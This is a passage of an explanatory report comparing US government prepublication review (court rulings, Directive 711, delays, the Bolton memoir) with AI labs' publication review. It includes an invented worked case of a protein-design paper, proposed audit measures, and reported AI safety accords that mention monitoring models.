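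An author who objects can appeal inside the agency and then go to court. Few sue, according to the Knight Institute's *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review*, because lawsuits are slow and expensive and judges nearly always defer to the agency on substance. The institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, is not neutral, because it helped bring the five officials' lawsuit.

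### The main court rulings

Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 and started writing about it. When the government learned that he was planning an article and a book, it asked a court to make him submit them for review before publication. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced his secrecy agreement, but only for classified information that wasn't already public. The judges also thought the CIA should respond within 30 days, because a slow review would make the restriction unreasonable. The ruling encouraged the CIA to formalise its review process. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, set up a Publications Review Board for current employees, and his successor extended the board's authority to former employees in 1977.

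In 1977, Frank Snepp, another CIA officer, published *Decent Interval*, a book about the fall of Saigon, without submitting it for review. The government conceded that the book revealed no classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court made him hand over his earnings from it because he had broken his promise to let the agency check it first. The majority thought an agency knows better than a single employee which details might expose a source. The justices ruled without hearing oral argument, and commentators from across the political spectrum criticised the decision.

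The *Snepp* ruling also makes it expensive to ignore a refusal. A former CIA officer writing as Ishmael Jones submitted his book and, by his account, spent 18 months in a review that cleared only footnotes. He then published without permission. A judge applied that ruling and found for the CIA, the Federation of American Scientists reported in *CIA Wins Ruling in Prepublication Review Dispute*.

Ralph McGehee, a retired CIA officer, submitted an article to the agency for the required review before publication. The article accused the CIA of deceiving the public about El Salvador. The agency cut passages it considered secret, and McGehee sued. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the cuts but ruled that judges must decide for themselves whether the CIA had classified the passages properly, while deferring to the agency's explanation if it is reasoned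 and detailed. Judges can examine the disputed text and the explanation in private.

Private inspection may leave an author's lawyer arguing against reasons they haven't read. In *Stillman v. CIA* (2003), a case about a nuclear scientist's manuscript on China's weapons programme, the same appeals court told the trial judge to try to settle the classification dispute in private before considering whether the scientist's lawyer could see the secret material.

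The five officials who sued in 2019 challenged the whole system rather than the redactions in any one book. They argued that it covered too many writings and too many people, gave reviewers vague standards and set no binding deadlines. The Fourth Circuit rejected all four arguments in June 2021. Niemeyer (2021), in *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines*, wrote for the court that the officials had given up their right to challenge the submission requirement by signing their agreements, and that the system was a reasonable way to protect a compelling interest. He compared it to a funnel, with a lot of material going in and only a little selected for redaction. He found that target dates for reviews were enough to defeat a challenge to the whole system, but did not decide whether the agencies had taken too long over particular books.

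The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 23 May 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*. That left the ruling in force but didn't mean the justices agreed with it. Authors can still contest individual redactions, and Federal News Network reported that the ruling would not necessarily hurt their chances.

### What Directive 711 requires

In 2017, the congressional intelligence committees told the Director of National Intelligence to write one review policy for all the intelligence agencies by October 2018. The director signed the policy, Intelligence Community Directive 711, on 12 July 2024, almost six years late. Its text accompanies the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* (2025).

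The directive covers anyone who has ever had access to classified intelligence through an intelligence agency. They must submit for review any material that a "fully-informed person" with such access "might reasonably deem to contain or be derived from" classified intelligence. That can include résumés, screenplays, book reviews and social media posts, but only if they were written in a personal capacity.

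| Step | Short work | Book or other long work |
|---|---|---|
| First agency refers the draft to others | 10 business days | 15 days |
| Other agencies answer | 15 business days | 45 days |
| Author gets one combined reply | 30 business days | 90 days |
| Author files an appeal | 60 business days | 60 business days |
| Agency decides the appeal | 30 business days | 30 business days |

Agencies need only "strive" to meet their deadlines for replying and deciding appeals, but the author's deadline for appealing has no such qualification. If a review takes more than 30 business days, the agency must explain the delay and send an update every four weeks. If an agency used all the time allowed for referring a short paper and getting answers, it would have five business days left to put together a reply.

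The reply must show which passages the author can publish, which need changes and which must stay secret. The agency must also record its reasons, but the directive doesn't clearly require it to share them with the author. To appeal, the author must identify the disputed passages and supply sources or other evidence that the information isn't classified, and an author who doesn't know why the reviewer objected has to guess what evidence would help.

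The person who decides the appeal can't be the one who made the first decision. This safeguard is weaker than the one proposed earlier for labs, because the directive allows one of these people to report to the other.

Other provisions protect authors more clearly. Only people needed for the review may see a draft, and subject specialists should see as little of it as possible. An agency may not punish an author for publishing what it approved, although the Justice Department could still prosecute the author. Each agency must log its submissions, replies and appeals, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must oversee an audit of each agency's figures at least every five years. Authors can't enforce any of this in court because the directive creates no legal rights.

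Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* praised the narrower submission standard and the required appeal, which at least half of the agencies' policies had lacked. It also listed several omissions:

- The directive sets no firm limit on how long a review can take.
- It covers people who saw only low-level secrets, or saw them decades ago.
- Reviewers may ask authors to remove some sensitive information that isn't classified.
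- Agencies don't have to give authors reasons or agree to meet them.
- Political appointees may still take part in reviews.

The most serious omission is probably a deadline, because without one an official can stop a book by delaying its review. The Knight Institute proposed limits of three days for pieces under 1,500 words, 14 days for those up to 10,000 words and 30 days for anything longer. An agency that missed its deadline could no longer punish the author for publishing without approval, but the author could still be prosecuted for revealing a secret. This is safer than treating silence as approval, because the author still has a strong reason to leave secrets out.

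The main change since 2024 is a clarification of the term "fully-informed person". Some readers had thought it required authors to submit everything, because nobody can know what such a person would think. The 2025 memorandum explains that authors should ask what a well-informed intelligence professional might reasonably conclude. For example, an author who only repeats an unclassified official statement needn't submit the text, but one who adds an explanation of how an operation worked may have to. Cautious authors will probably keep submitting more than they must, because they remain responsible for any secret they reveal.

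Agencies had until January 2025 to adopt policies that follow the directive. Progress reports to the Director of National Intelligence were due in July 2025 and July 2026, but the directive doesn't require anyone to publish them. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of whether reviews have become faster.

A dispute reported in July 2026 may be an early test. Fondacaro (2026), in *CIA Demands Navy Vet Delete Entire Manuscript*, reported that the CIA had told Zachary Young to delete an entire book about his defamation case against CNN. A second report, *CIA Issues Contradictory Letters Shooting Down CNN Defamation Tell-All Book*, followed later that month. Both appeared on NewsBusters, a conservative site that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the news, so they are weak evidence without independent confirmation. If they are right, the CIA would have to explain why it could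 not clear any passage of a book about a public trial.

### How long reviews take and how often authors win

Richard Immerman, a historian who had worked for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, submitted a short history of the CIA for review in January 2013. By his account, he had cited public sources for every fact. Nearly six months later, the office sent him extensive redactions without explanation and ordered him to remove citations to newspaper articles.

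Immerman appealed, and several weeks later the office let him restore a significant portion of the text. In September, he met two CIA officials, who let him restore more with revised wording. The published book contained about 80% of the material that the agencies had first redacted. Federal News Network reported that nearly 80% of the redactions were cleared after an appeal, but some of that material was restored through the meeting, and some was reworded.

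The figure also doesn't measure how often appeals succeed. It is one author's allegation, which the courts presumed to be true because the government had asked them to dismiss the case before anyone tested the evidence. Many authors never appeal. Edgar disagreed with some of his redactions but accepted them because he feared that his book would become outdated and that annoyed reviewers would take longer over his next one.

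Government reviewers, like company lawyers, take less risk when they refuse than when they approve. Kel McClanahan, a lawyer who runs the group National Security Counselors, told Federal News Network that there was "no disincentive to over redact".

Readers had a rare chance to check reviewers' work on a war memoir by Anthony Shaffer, an Army Reserve officer. Shaffer had shown the book to his Reserve superiors but not to the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to *Shaffer v. Defense Intelligence Agency*. In 2010 the Defense Department bought up copies of the first edition, but some had already reached the public, so people could compare them with the redacted second edition. The cuts included "SIGINT", a common abbreviation for signals intelligence, the interception of communications.

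The CIA's delays have grown along with its workload. It received 43 submissions in 1977 and more than 8,400 in 2015, including about 3,400 manuscripts. In 1983, the head of its review board told Congress that the average review took 13 days. The complaint quotes a later draft report by the CIA's inspector general, which projected that book-length manuscripts would take "over a year" because of their complexity and a large backlog. The Intercept's *Widespread Censorship of Former Government Employees Violates the First Amendment, Lawsuit Says* (2019) reported this as an average of a year, but the quoted sentence is a forecast, not a measurement of completed reviews.

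Waits vary a lot. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst who often criticises the agency, usually got an answer in less than two months, but he waited 11 months for a decision on his book *Whistleblower at the CIA*, and his publisher threatened to cancel the contract. The Defense Department was supposed to review a book on interrogation by Mark Fallon, a former counterterrorism investigator, in 30 working days but took 233 days, according to First Amendment Watch's *Prepublication Review*. Courthouse News reported that Nada Bakos, who had helped the CIA hunt a terrorist leader, submitted a manuscript in 2015 and said she heard back in 2017.

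Hillary Clinton and James Comey, the former FBI director, waited less than the CIA's projected year for reviews of their memoirs, though the comparison is unfair because neither was a former CIA employee. The Intercept reported that Clinton's review took seven weeks and Comey's took eight. Krishnan, in *New Documents Point to Special Treatment for Favored Officials*, reports instead that Comey's was finished within seven weeks and Clinton's within eight. Krishnan's version is probably more reliable, because she worked for the Knight Institute, which had obtained the documents.

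The case of Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, is better evidence of favouritism. His staffer asked the agency to hurry its review of his book, explaining that it "lauds and praises the Agency", and later thanked the review board for "moving mountains". An AI lab could check for the same bias by comparing review times for papers that flatter its products and papers that criticise them.

### John Bolton's book

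John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser in 2018 and 2019, later wrote a critical memoir, *The Room Where It Happened*. According to Just Security, an experienced career official and a colleague spent hundreds of hours on the manuscript. The career official went through it line by line with Bolton and concluded that it no longer contained classified information. Officials at the National Security Council and the White House Counsel's Office then told her not to issue a final decision. A political appointee who had never done this kind of review started another one, apparently to delay the book.

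Bolton went ahead without final approval. In June 2020 the government sued and asked for an injunction against publication. Judge Royce Lamberth refused because the publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies and many newsrooms had the book, so an injunction could no longer keep its contents secret. But he thought Bolton had probably exposed classified information and could lose his profits and be prosecuted. The Justice Department dropped the lawsuit and a related inquiry in June 2021, so no court made a final ruling on whether the appointee or the career official was right.

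In a different case, Bolton agreed in a plea deal to forfeit $2.25 million, about what he had earned from the memoir. He pleaded guilty in June 2026 to unlawfully keeping national defence information, after using personal email to send classified notes to his wife and daughter. A hacker linked to Iran had broken into his account. On 4 December a judge sentenced him to six months in prison, according to ABC News' *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months over classified docs* (2026). The conviction concerned the notes, so it doesn't show that the published book contained secrets.

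An AI lab would have even less time to get an injunction, because a publisher has to print and ship a book, while an author can post a paper online in minutes. Other people may copy the paper before the lab's lawyers can act. For a hazardous paper, the lab therefore has to rely on controlling access beforehand.

### How a company's position differs

| | Government prepublication review | An AI lab's publication review |
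|---|---|---|
| Limit on the employer's power | The First Amendment | Mainly contracts and employment law |
| What the author submits | Mostly personal writing | Work done for the company |
| Reason for refusal | The text contains classified information | A hazard, a trade secret, embarrassment or something else |
| Internal appeal | Required in intelligence agencies | No published right at the leading labs |
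| Outside review | A federal court can read the text in private | Usually none for the refusal itself |
| Penalty for publishing anyway | Loss of earnings or clearance, and prosecution if secrets get out | Dismissal or a lawsuit |

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private employers. When a government agency stops a former employee's book, a judge must weigh the author's interest in speaking against the agency's interest in secrecy, though the agency usually wins. Google's researchers can't make a constitutional claim against the company for refusing a paper. They could raise one if Google asked a court to forbid publication, because courts are part of the government, but their confidentiality agreements would probably weaken the argument.

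Government employees have weaker rights over papers they write as part of their jobs than over personal writing. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties. A government chemist whose agency won't release an official report is therefore in much the same position as a researcher whose lab refuses a paper. Comparing the lab researcher with a retired spy who writes a memoir at home makes the government look more generous than it is.

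Classification gives government reviewers a standard that labs lack. American officials use three levels, according to whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, damage it seriously or cause "exceptionally grave damage". Often, somebody has classified the information before the author starts writing, so the reviewer compares the draft with that earlier decision. At a lab, the reviewer is usually the first to judge the danger, and does so while reading the finished paper. A lab could reduce this difference by labelling sensitive projects at the start, as Conjecture's policy did.

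The standard is less precise than it looks. Immerman's first reviewers and the officials who heard his objections disagreed about much of the same text, even though Niemeyer described most of the categories as binary, since information either is classified or isn't. Goodman and Fallon both believed that their reviewers had used secrecy to hide embarrassment, which the classification order forbids. Even so, the standard gives an author a definition to argue from before a judge, which a researcher lacks when a lab calls a paper "strategic".

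The biggest practical difference between government review and an AI lab's review is the role of the courts. Since *McGehee*, agencies have had a reason to prepare a detailed explanation, because a judge may read the disputed passage and ask for one. Judges in trade-secret lawsuits can also examine documents in private, but a researcher whose lab refuses a paper normally has no legal claim that would bring it before a judge. Satrajit Chatterjee's lawsuit against Google, for instance, did not challenge the refusal itself.

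The *Snepp* remedy would hardly work for a company, because research papers seldom earn their authors money to hand over. Labs can threaten to dismiss researchers instead, but this threat is weaker against those who already have an offer from a rival.

A lab could use a contract to give its authors some of the protections that the Constitution gives government employees. A CIA officer's secrecy agreement is a contract, though the officer makes most of the promises in it. An AI lab could add promises of its own, such as written reasons for its decision, a deadline for making it, and the right to have an independent arbitrator read the paper in private. If the lab broke those promises, the author could ask a court to enforce them.

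## A worked case from first flag to appeal, and how to audit it

The paper in this case is invented, along with its dates, reviewers and results. It goes through the forms, panels and time limits proposed in earlier sections. No lab is known to use this combination.

Researchers at a large AI lab have built a model that designs proteins to bind to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a tumour. On Wednesday 7 April 2027 they submit a paper for publication review, along with the code and several versions of the model. The conference deadline is 30 days later, on 7 May.

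### The decision file

The lab keeps one file for the paper. Everyone who raises, answers or decides an objection adds a dated entry under their own name. Days in the table are calendar days from submission.

| Day | Who wrote the entry | Ground | What they wrote | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lead author | None | Questionnaire: the paper includes laboratory steps, and the authors tested the model on toxins | First reading due on day 2 |
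| 2 | First reader | Hazard | Flag: one version of the model might help someone disguise a toxin from the companies that screen DNA orders | Outside reports due by 23 April |
| 5 | Product manager | Commercial | Request for a six-month embargo on the training method | Would end on 12 October |
| 7 | Head of research | Commercial | Embargo refused, because a rival published the method in February | Closed |
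| 8 | Outside toxin expert | Hazard | Advice to withhold three items | None |
| 9 | Outside screening expert | Hazard | Advice to withhold only the toxin version of the model | None |
| 12 | Hazard panel | Hazard | Paper approved without the three items, by three votes to none | Review of each hold by 19 April 2028 |
| 14 | Authors | Hazard | Appeal on all three items | Ruling due by 12 May |
| 21 | Appeal panel of three new people | Hazard | Two items restored, one still withheld | Review by 19 April 2028 |

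The outside reviewers could start quickly because the lab already had contracts with them. The hazard panel never saw the product manager's request. One of its members had recently written a paper with one of the authors, so a deputy voted instead.

The panel gave a separate reason for each item and named an event that would end the hold before its review date.

| Item | Panel's reason | Hold ends early if | Authors' argument | Result of appeal |
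|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of proteins used in training | It would save someone the work of choosing toxins | The list appears elsewhere | Another group had already published it | Restored |
| Laboratory protocol | The toxin expert thought one step was unpublished | The step appears elsewhere | The step is in an equipment maker's manual | Restored |
| Version of the model trained further on toxins | Screening software misses some of its designs | The main screening companies can detect them | Free tools can do the same | Withheld, but vetted researchers can apply to use it |

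The appeal panel checked the authors' three factual claims and didn't vote again on how much risk to accept. The list and the manual were public, as the authors had said. But their third argument failed, because the screening expert had found that the software detected designs from the free tools but missed those from the new model.

In its first decision, the hazard panel simply followed its more cautious adviser. It might have avoided the appeal by asking the toxin expert to search for the protocol step before voting. The chair did well to tell the screening companies about the gap on day 9, as soon as the screening expert confirmed it. That let the companies start the repair that would end the last hold.

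Once the chief executive's five working days to object had passed, the authors could submit the shorter version from 26 April and the fuller one from 5 May, two days before the deadline, so their appeal never put the whole paper at risk.

They were also lucky. If the outside reviewers and then the panel had each used the ten working days allowed, the first decision would have come on 7 May, the day of the conference deadline. The whole process could have lasted about 12 weeks if a late vote had passed to a deputy, the appeal had run to its full length and the chief executive had taken all five days. Authors who want to be sure they have time to appeal should submit three months before their deadline, which is a serious drawback of these rules in a field that moves this fast.

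### The same paper in a process that stalls

Now suppose the lab has no review deadline, no separate forms and no appeal. The paper and the experts' opinions are the same.

On day 2 the first reader emails the research lead, a lawyer, a policy adviser and the product manager, raising "safety and competitive concerns". All four must agree before the paper can go out, and nobody takes over from someone who doesn't answer. If each has an 80% chance of answering within ten days, and they answer independently, the chance that all four do is 41%.

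The experts' reports arrive by day 10 and disagree, as before. The lawyer asks the authors for a fuller risk assessment, which takes them a week. On day 20 the authors point out that a rival has already published the training method. The product manager drops the commercial objection, but the policy adviser says the safety concerns remain. Nobody has written down which passages cause those concerns, so the authors don't know what to rebut. They offer to remove the toxin version of the model, but no single person has the authority to accept.

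The conference deadline passes on day 30. On day 41 the research lead suggests returning to the paper after the next product launch.

The paper has stalled after receiving advice but before receiving a decision. Nobody has refused it, so a right to appeal refusals wouldn't help. The proposed appeal rules therefore also cover missed deadlines. A stall of this length is believable, given that Satrajit Chatterjee says he waited 20 weeks for Google's first answer.

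In the stalled process, nobody is responsible for telling the screening companies, so their software keeps missing the designs. An executive who asks only whether anything dangerous got out would still rate the two processes equally, because both keep the toxin version away from the public.

### What an auditor can measure

An auditor with a year of these files can calculate six simple measures. Each can make a bad process look good, so the auditor should publish the raw counts as well.

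The auditor should calculate the median number of days separately for each tier (papers cleared by the first reader, settled by specialists or decided by the panel). The invented paper took 12 days to a first decision and 21 to a final one, so the auditor has to choose one of these measures and use it throughout. The median can also miss long delays. If 13 papers reach the panel in a year, nine get an answer in 12 days and four are still waiting after 200, the median is 12 days whether or not the auditor includes the four. The longest wait and the number of undecided papers would show these delays.

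The share of refusals by ground is supposed to show why a lab withholds research. If the auditor counts only refused papers, the invented paper is left out because the panel approved it. Counting withheld passages would include it, but a reviewer could then change the shares by splitting one objection into three. Reviewers can also mislabel their reasons. In the earlier example of 40 withheld papers or passages, adding 4 false hazard labels to the 8 correct ones would raise the hazard share from 20% to 30%. The auditor can test the labels by showing an outside expert the 12 passages without the forms and asking which ones are dangerous.

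The success rate of appeals is hard to interpret. A high rate may mean that first decisions are poor, or that authors appeal only when they are sure of winning. A low rate may mean that first decisions are good, or that the appeal panel dislikes contradicting colleagues. There will also be few appeals. If a lab hears four a year and each has an even chance of success, all four will fail about one year in 16 by luck. The rate also depends on the counting method, since the invented appeal could count as one success out of one or as two out of three.

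The number of appeals can mislead more than the success rate, because authors who are afraid to appeal look the same in the count as those who are satisfied. Suppose two labs each withhold 40 items. At one, authors disagree with 4 of the decisions and appeal all 4. At the other, they disagree with 20 but are too afraid to appeal more than 4. Both labs report an appeal rate of 10%. Timothy Edgar, who accepted redactions he disagreed with rather than annoy his government reviewers, would not appear in any count of appeals. An auditor can look for people like him by using an anonymous survey to ask authors whether they agreed with a decision and, if not, why they let it stand. The auditor could also compare the appeal rates of junior and senior authors, and check whether people who appealed got worse performance ratings the following year.

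A hold is overdue if its review date has passed and nobody has reopened it. A lab can avoid overdue holds by renewing each one on its due date with the same sentence, so the auditor should count how many renewals include a new reason. Holds that end when a particular event happens are easier to neglect. If the screening companies repair their software in November 2027 and nobody at the lab notices, the hold on the toxin version won't look overdue until April 2028, even though the reason for it is gone. The form should name someone to watch for the event.

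The auditor also needs to check recusals. The invented file contains one, but if a year's minutes contain none, either nobody had a conflict or nobody declared it. The auditor can find out which by looking for the authors' names in the panel members' own publications. Frequent recusals can also be a problem, because a specialist who steps aside from half the papers is too close to the lab's authors, and the deputy is making the decisions in the specialist's place.

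These measures only work if somebody opened a file. They would miss a study that a manager dropped before there was a draft, so the auditor should also interview researchers about work they didn't finish.

### What outside audits of AI companies cover

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The audits apparently won't cover how the companies review papers before publication. The accord is under 400 words long and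 includes no stated mechanism for holding a company liable if it breaks its promises, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

The accord had no dates at first. The White House published some on 3 December after a meeting with the companies, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
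- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

None of the reported commitments mentions publication review. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes controls that monitor models' alignment and stop them from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Duball's *White House, major AI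 developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the accord also promises to give oversight staff enough power, but the purpose is to control models, not to protect reviewers or authors.

The internal controls are meant to cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical threats. Biosecurity comes closest to overlapping with publication review, so an auditor might test whether the protein model in this invented case will redesign a toxin when a user asks. But the auditor would have no obvious reason to ask why the lab cut a protocol from the paper, or who heard the authors' appeal.

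The US government's plans for checking AI before release also concern models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June executive order that calls for a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release.

Wheeler (2026) explains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is a weakness if a company wants an easy audit, but it also lets a lab add publication review to its auditor's contract without anyone's permission. The lab could also put a time limit for reviewing papers into its January standards.

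This would probably be one of the auditor's easier jobs. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, but a missed deadline or an unsigned form doesn't become harder to spot when the models improve. The auditor would need to see the refused drafts, talk to authors without their managers present and have the right to publish the counts. If only the board committee saw the counts, a researcher choosing between two labs still couldn't compare how they treat a flagged paper.
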